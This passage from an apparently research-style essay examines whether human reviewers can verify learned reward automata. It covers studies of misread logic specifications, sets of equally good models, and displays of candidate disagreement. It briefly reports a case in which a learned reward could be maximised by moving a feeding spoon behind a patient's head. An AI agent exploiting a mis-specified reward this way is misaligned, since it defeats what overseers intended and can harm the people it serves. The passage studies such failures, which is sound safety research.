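The reviewer reads the diagram correctly, finds nothing wrong and approves it. She now knows that this automaton gives dd a low score. But unless she asks the person, the data are still the same four answers, and 27 of the 54 candidates still give dd a high score. Her approval covers only this automaton, so if an engineer reruns the learner with a newer solver or a different merging order, somebody has to read the new result, which may be one of those 27.

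Getting the same result every time is little evidence that no other result fits, because a learner that applies the same procedure to nearly the same data will tend to return the same result anyway. Bewley and colleagues regrow their tree from scratch at each update, because extending the old tree locked in poor early solutions. They observe that the rules still tend to settle down as comparisons accumulate, but this could happen even if many other trees fit the data.

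### Whether people read specifications correctly

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested how well people read signal temporal logic, a language for constraints on behaviour over time. Their 62 participants ranged from members of the public to specialists in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid, deciding whether every plan the specification allowed would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

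Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every allowed plan won, so calling everything valid would have scored about 50%. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred the text. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who reported the most familiarity were as confident when wrong as when right.

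For a reviewer, the direction of the errors is more worrying than their number, because participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. They also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the papers' own authors.

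In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications, using 55 adults in a similar game. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups had to draw three winning trajectories before approving a specification, or one losing trajectory before rejecting it. For one of these groups, software refused any trajectory that broke the specification. Accuracy was 67% for the group with the software, 66% for the group that drew without it, and 62% for a control group that drew nothing. These differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Participants who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often drawn trajectories that satisfied it, so they had apparently found winning trajectories it allowed but missed the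 losing ones it also allowed.

If reviewers tend to approve the automata they inspect, their approval is weak evidence that an automaton is sound. Suppose a reviewer passes 80% of sound automata and 60% of faulty ones. If an automaton has a 50% chance of being sound, her approval raises that chance to only 57%.

Neither study used learned reward automata, which may be easier to read because a reader can trace a sequence through a transition table one event at a time. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic, in which people judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. Those people did better than participants who had to consider every possible plan, but they also had training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three. And approving a reward requires judging every sequence, which is harder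 than judging one.

A program can do some of that work, but only after the reviewer has thought of a requirement to check, such as "no high score unless a d comes at some point after a k". The program runs the candidate automaton beside a small automaton for the requirement and searches for a violation. Checking this requirement would catch 36 of the 54 candidates.

Simplifying the reward before anyone reads it may also help. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) turn a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one and report that the result is often much easier to understand. For automata, minimisation provides some of this simplification, and reversing potential shaping can remove a misleading bonus such as the one for taking the key, as long as no episode ends with the agent merely holding it. This helps with the first premise but not the third,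 because the rewritten machine fits the person's answers exactly as well as the original.

It would also be useful to test the reviewer's understanding of the automaton. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes studies that measured how well people understood a reward by asking them to predict the agent's actions or pick its best trajectory. It found no comprehensive way to assess this understanding. A basic test is easy to set for an automaton because a program can compute the right answers. Before signing off, the reviewer would look at a dozen pairs of sequences and say which sequence in each pair the automaton ranks higher.

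### How the reading load grows

The key-and-door table has six transitions. When the labels record p yes/no features, there are up to 2^p different events, so an automaton with n states has up to

n · 2^p

transitions. With 10 states and 10 features that is 10,240. At ten seconds each, reading them would take more than 28 hours.

The number of states can also grow quickly. One task in *FORM* (2025), which proposes reward machines that use first-order logic, is to visit all the yellow checkpoints in any order. An ordinary automaton needs a separate state for every combination of checkpoints already visited, so ten checkpoints require 1,024 states.

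Diagrams avoid most of this by labeling each arrow with a condition. With ten features, an arrow marked "key" covers 512 events, and the whole machine may fit on a page. The reader then has to interpret logical conditions, which is closer to what Siu and colleagues tested. The short label also hides how few of those events the person judged. If the person answers 100 comparisons, each between two sequences of 20 events, the sequences contain 4,000 events in total and use at most 4,000 of the 10,240 transitions. At least 6,240 transitions, or 61%, could lead anywhere without contradicting an answer. Some of those events may be impossible in practice, but the diagram doesn't show which.

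### Sets of equally good models

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same difficulty in models that predict labels. They use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that perform within some tolerance of the best one, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The candidate set is similar, but it has a size limit and allows no error.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes equally good models that make different predictions for the same case from those that make the same prediction using different features. The 54 candidates differ in the first way, while the four-state copy with its redundant "tried door" state is closer to the second. The second kind of difference is hard to establish for neural networks, and the paper warns that differences between feature-importance maps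 don't prove that two models work differently. For automata, minimising both shows whether they differ only in redundant states.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained neural policies to imitate the same expert, starting from different random seeds, and used a model checker to confirm that some behaved identically in the environment. The importance rankings of the inputs still differed between these policies, and combinations of them coped better with changes to the environment than single policies did. So an explanation of one policy may not hold for another that behaves identically.

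Small decision trees are among the few kinds of model for which researchers can list every version that performs about equally well. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) did this for a version of COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They found more than two million sparse trees that performed about equally well, and about 52% of the people in the data received conflicting predictions from them. Any one of those trees is easy to read, but reading it would not show that another would have decided the case differently.

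Listing every near-optimal tree takes a lot of computation. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four on just 20 yes/no features. Earlier methods kept the problem manageable by allowing only a few cut-off points for each numerical feature. ArborEnum handles all the cut-offs, and on one data set it listed every near-optimal tree in 23 minutes, while the only other exact method to finish took 24 hours. As the search added cut-offs, it usually found the important features early, but the number of cases with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. A partial search may therefore give a fair idea of what good models look like but understate how much their predictions differ.

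A small sample can come close if it is varied enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicts for 48% of people with only 500 trees from ordinary training runs. In a separate experiment on employment data, they found the fewest conflicts when they changed only the tree settings and random seed, and many more when they resampled the training data. For automata, this suggests that rerunning a solver with new seeds on the same answers may not be enough. A learner could also fit automata to random subsets of the answers and keep those that fit the full set.

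### Showing where the candidates disagree

Frohnapfel and colleagues measure how much models disagree about a single case by its conflict ratio, the share of models on the losing side of a vote. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. The table applies the same measure to all 15 sequences of up to three events in the key-and-door task, with the 54 candidates as the models.

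| Sequences | Candidates giving a high score, out of 54 | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| dd | 27 | 0.50 |
| kkd | 24 | 0.44 |
| kk, kdk, kdd | 18 each | 0.33 |
| dkd | 39 | 0.28 |
| dkk | 12 | 0.22 |
| dk, ddk, ddd | 9 each | 0.17 |
| kkk | 6 | 0.11 |
| empty, k, d | 0 each | 0 |
| kd | 54 | 0 |

The candidates agree on only four sequences, the ones that the person judged. A reviewer who sees this list beside the diagram can tell that the person's answers don't settle whether dd should score low, and she can ask the person. A program should choose which sequences to show, because participants who chose their own examples in the study by Hurley and colleagues tended to miss the ones that mattered. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing people several specifications and asking which is valid, or displaying examples of behaviour next to each one, but they had not tested either idea.

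Existing software for predictive models offers other displays. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) groups thousands of good decision trees by their decision paths and lets users filter them and open several side by side. The dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) shows the range of predictions for each case and the most important features in each model. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), the question of which equally good models to show a user is largely unexplored. Browsing is also less useful when many entries are near-duplicates, as some of the more than 1,000 machines in the block-stacking task probably were.

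The simplest change to the diagram is to draw forced transitions as solid arrows and the others as dashed ones. To test whether an arrow is forced, a solver searches again with the added condition that the arrow leads somewhere else. If no candidate within the state limit fits the preferences, the arrow is forced. Candidates may number their states differently, so the condition has to refer to histories. For example, d from "start" is forced to return there if d and the empty sequence lead to the same state in every candidate. This takes one search per arrow, and each search can be slow, but the solver can skip any arrow that no compared sequence uses, because such an arrow can't be forced.

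With the first four answers, the reviewer would see two solid arrows, which represent "take the key, then open the door", and four dashed ones. The caption has to state the limit on the number of states, because changing it can change which arrows are solid. With all nine answers and at most three states, every arrow is solid. If the limit is four, the rule under which an early attempt jams the lock also fits, and the arrow for d from "start" becomes dashed. The two arrows that were solid at first stay solid at any limit, because an automaton can fit the answers only if the empty sequence, k and kd lead to three different states.

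### Rewards that use the whole candidate set

An engineer could build the disagreement into the reward instead of telling the reviewer about it, for example by adding a third output, "unknown", for every sequence on which the candidates disagree. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend involving a human in decisions about people when the conflict ratio is high. A human can review a few disputed loan applications. But an agent in training may run through many thousands of episodes, and 11 of the 15 shortest key-and-door sequences would be labeled "unknown", so the engineer eventually has to replace "unknown" with a number.

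A cautious approach is to train the agent to maximise its lowest score across the candidates. Suppose low is 0 and high is 1 in all 54 automata. If the agent may stop whenever it likes, this approach works. The agent takes the key, opens the door and stops, because kd scores 1 in every candidate. The approach fails if every episode lasts exactly three events, because eight of the 54 candidates give a low score to all eight possible sequences. In one of them, d leads from "start" to "after k", k leads from there back to "start", and both events lead from "after kd" to "start". The lowest score is then 0 whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to prefer opening the door to walking into it three times. Measuring how far the agent falls short of the best attainable score under each candidate would stop these eight from affecting the choice, since all behaviour scores equally under them.

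A higher state limit makes worst-case training more conservative. With enough states, every sequence the person never judged gets a low score from some candidate, so the agent can only repeat what the person has already approved. With three or more score levels, the worst candidate also depends on how the learner scales each candidate's scores, because comparisons don't determine their sizes.

Averaging the candidates' scores is a less cautious approach. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses a related approach for predictive models, which finds the regions where two models disagree substantially and moves their predictions closer together there. With the 54 candidates weighted equally and three events per episode, the highest average is 0.72, for dkd, in which the agent tries the locked door, fetches the key and then opens the door. The intended automaton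 also gives this sequence a high score, so the result is acceptable, but the pointless first attempt comes from the candidates' disagreement about what happens after the door opens. The average also depends on the weights, which the person's answers don't determine.

### A readable guess against an unreadable model

Defenders of inspection can still argue that reading an automaton is better than relying on the usual alternative, a neural reward model that nobody can read. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural rewards on 52,326 simulated preferences in each of three robot tasks. The rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, but agents trained on them did far worse than agents trained on the true reward, succeeding 60% of the time instead of 99% at feeding a patient, 10%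 instead of 83% at reaching a target, and 1% instead of 97% at scratching an itch.

In the feeding task, the spoon in the training data nearly always approached from in front of the patient's face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both rules fit the data, but the robot could get the most reward under the learned rule by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. Tien and colleagues traced the fault with saliency maps, which show how strongly each input affects the output. If the rule had been written out as "more reward the further back the spoon goes", a reviewer could have rejected it without seeing the other candidates.

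A reviewer can catch faults that look wrong, such as a reward for trying a locked door twice. It is harder to judge whether picking up the key again after opening the door should bring the score back down. The person who gave the preferences may think of this as undoing the task, or may not care. Two thirds of the candidates differ from the intended automaton on this sequence, and either version would look reasonable to a reviewer who had only the diagram.

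*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trains ten neural reward models on the same preferences and measures how much their scores for the same response vary. Nobody can read these models, but a large variance is a sign that the preferences leave the reward for that response open, which a single automaton with six identical-looking arrows can't show. Agreement is less informative because the ten models share the same underlying language model and differ only in a small final layer. None of these studies compared reviewers who read automata with reviewers who used saliency maps or variances, so we don't know how many more faults the first group would catch.
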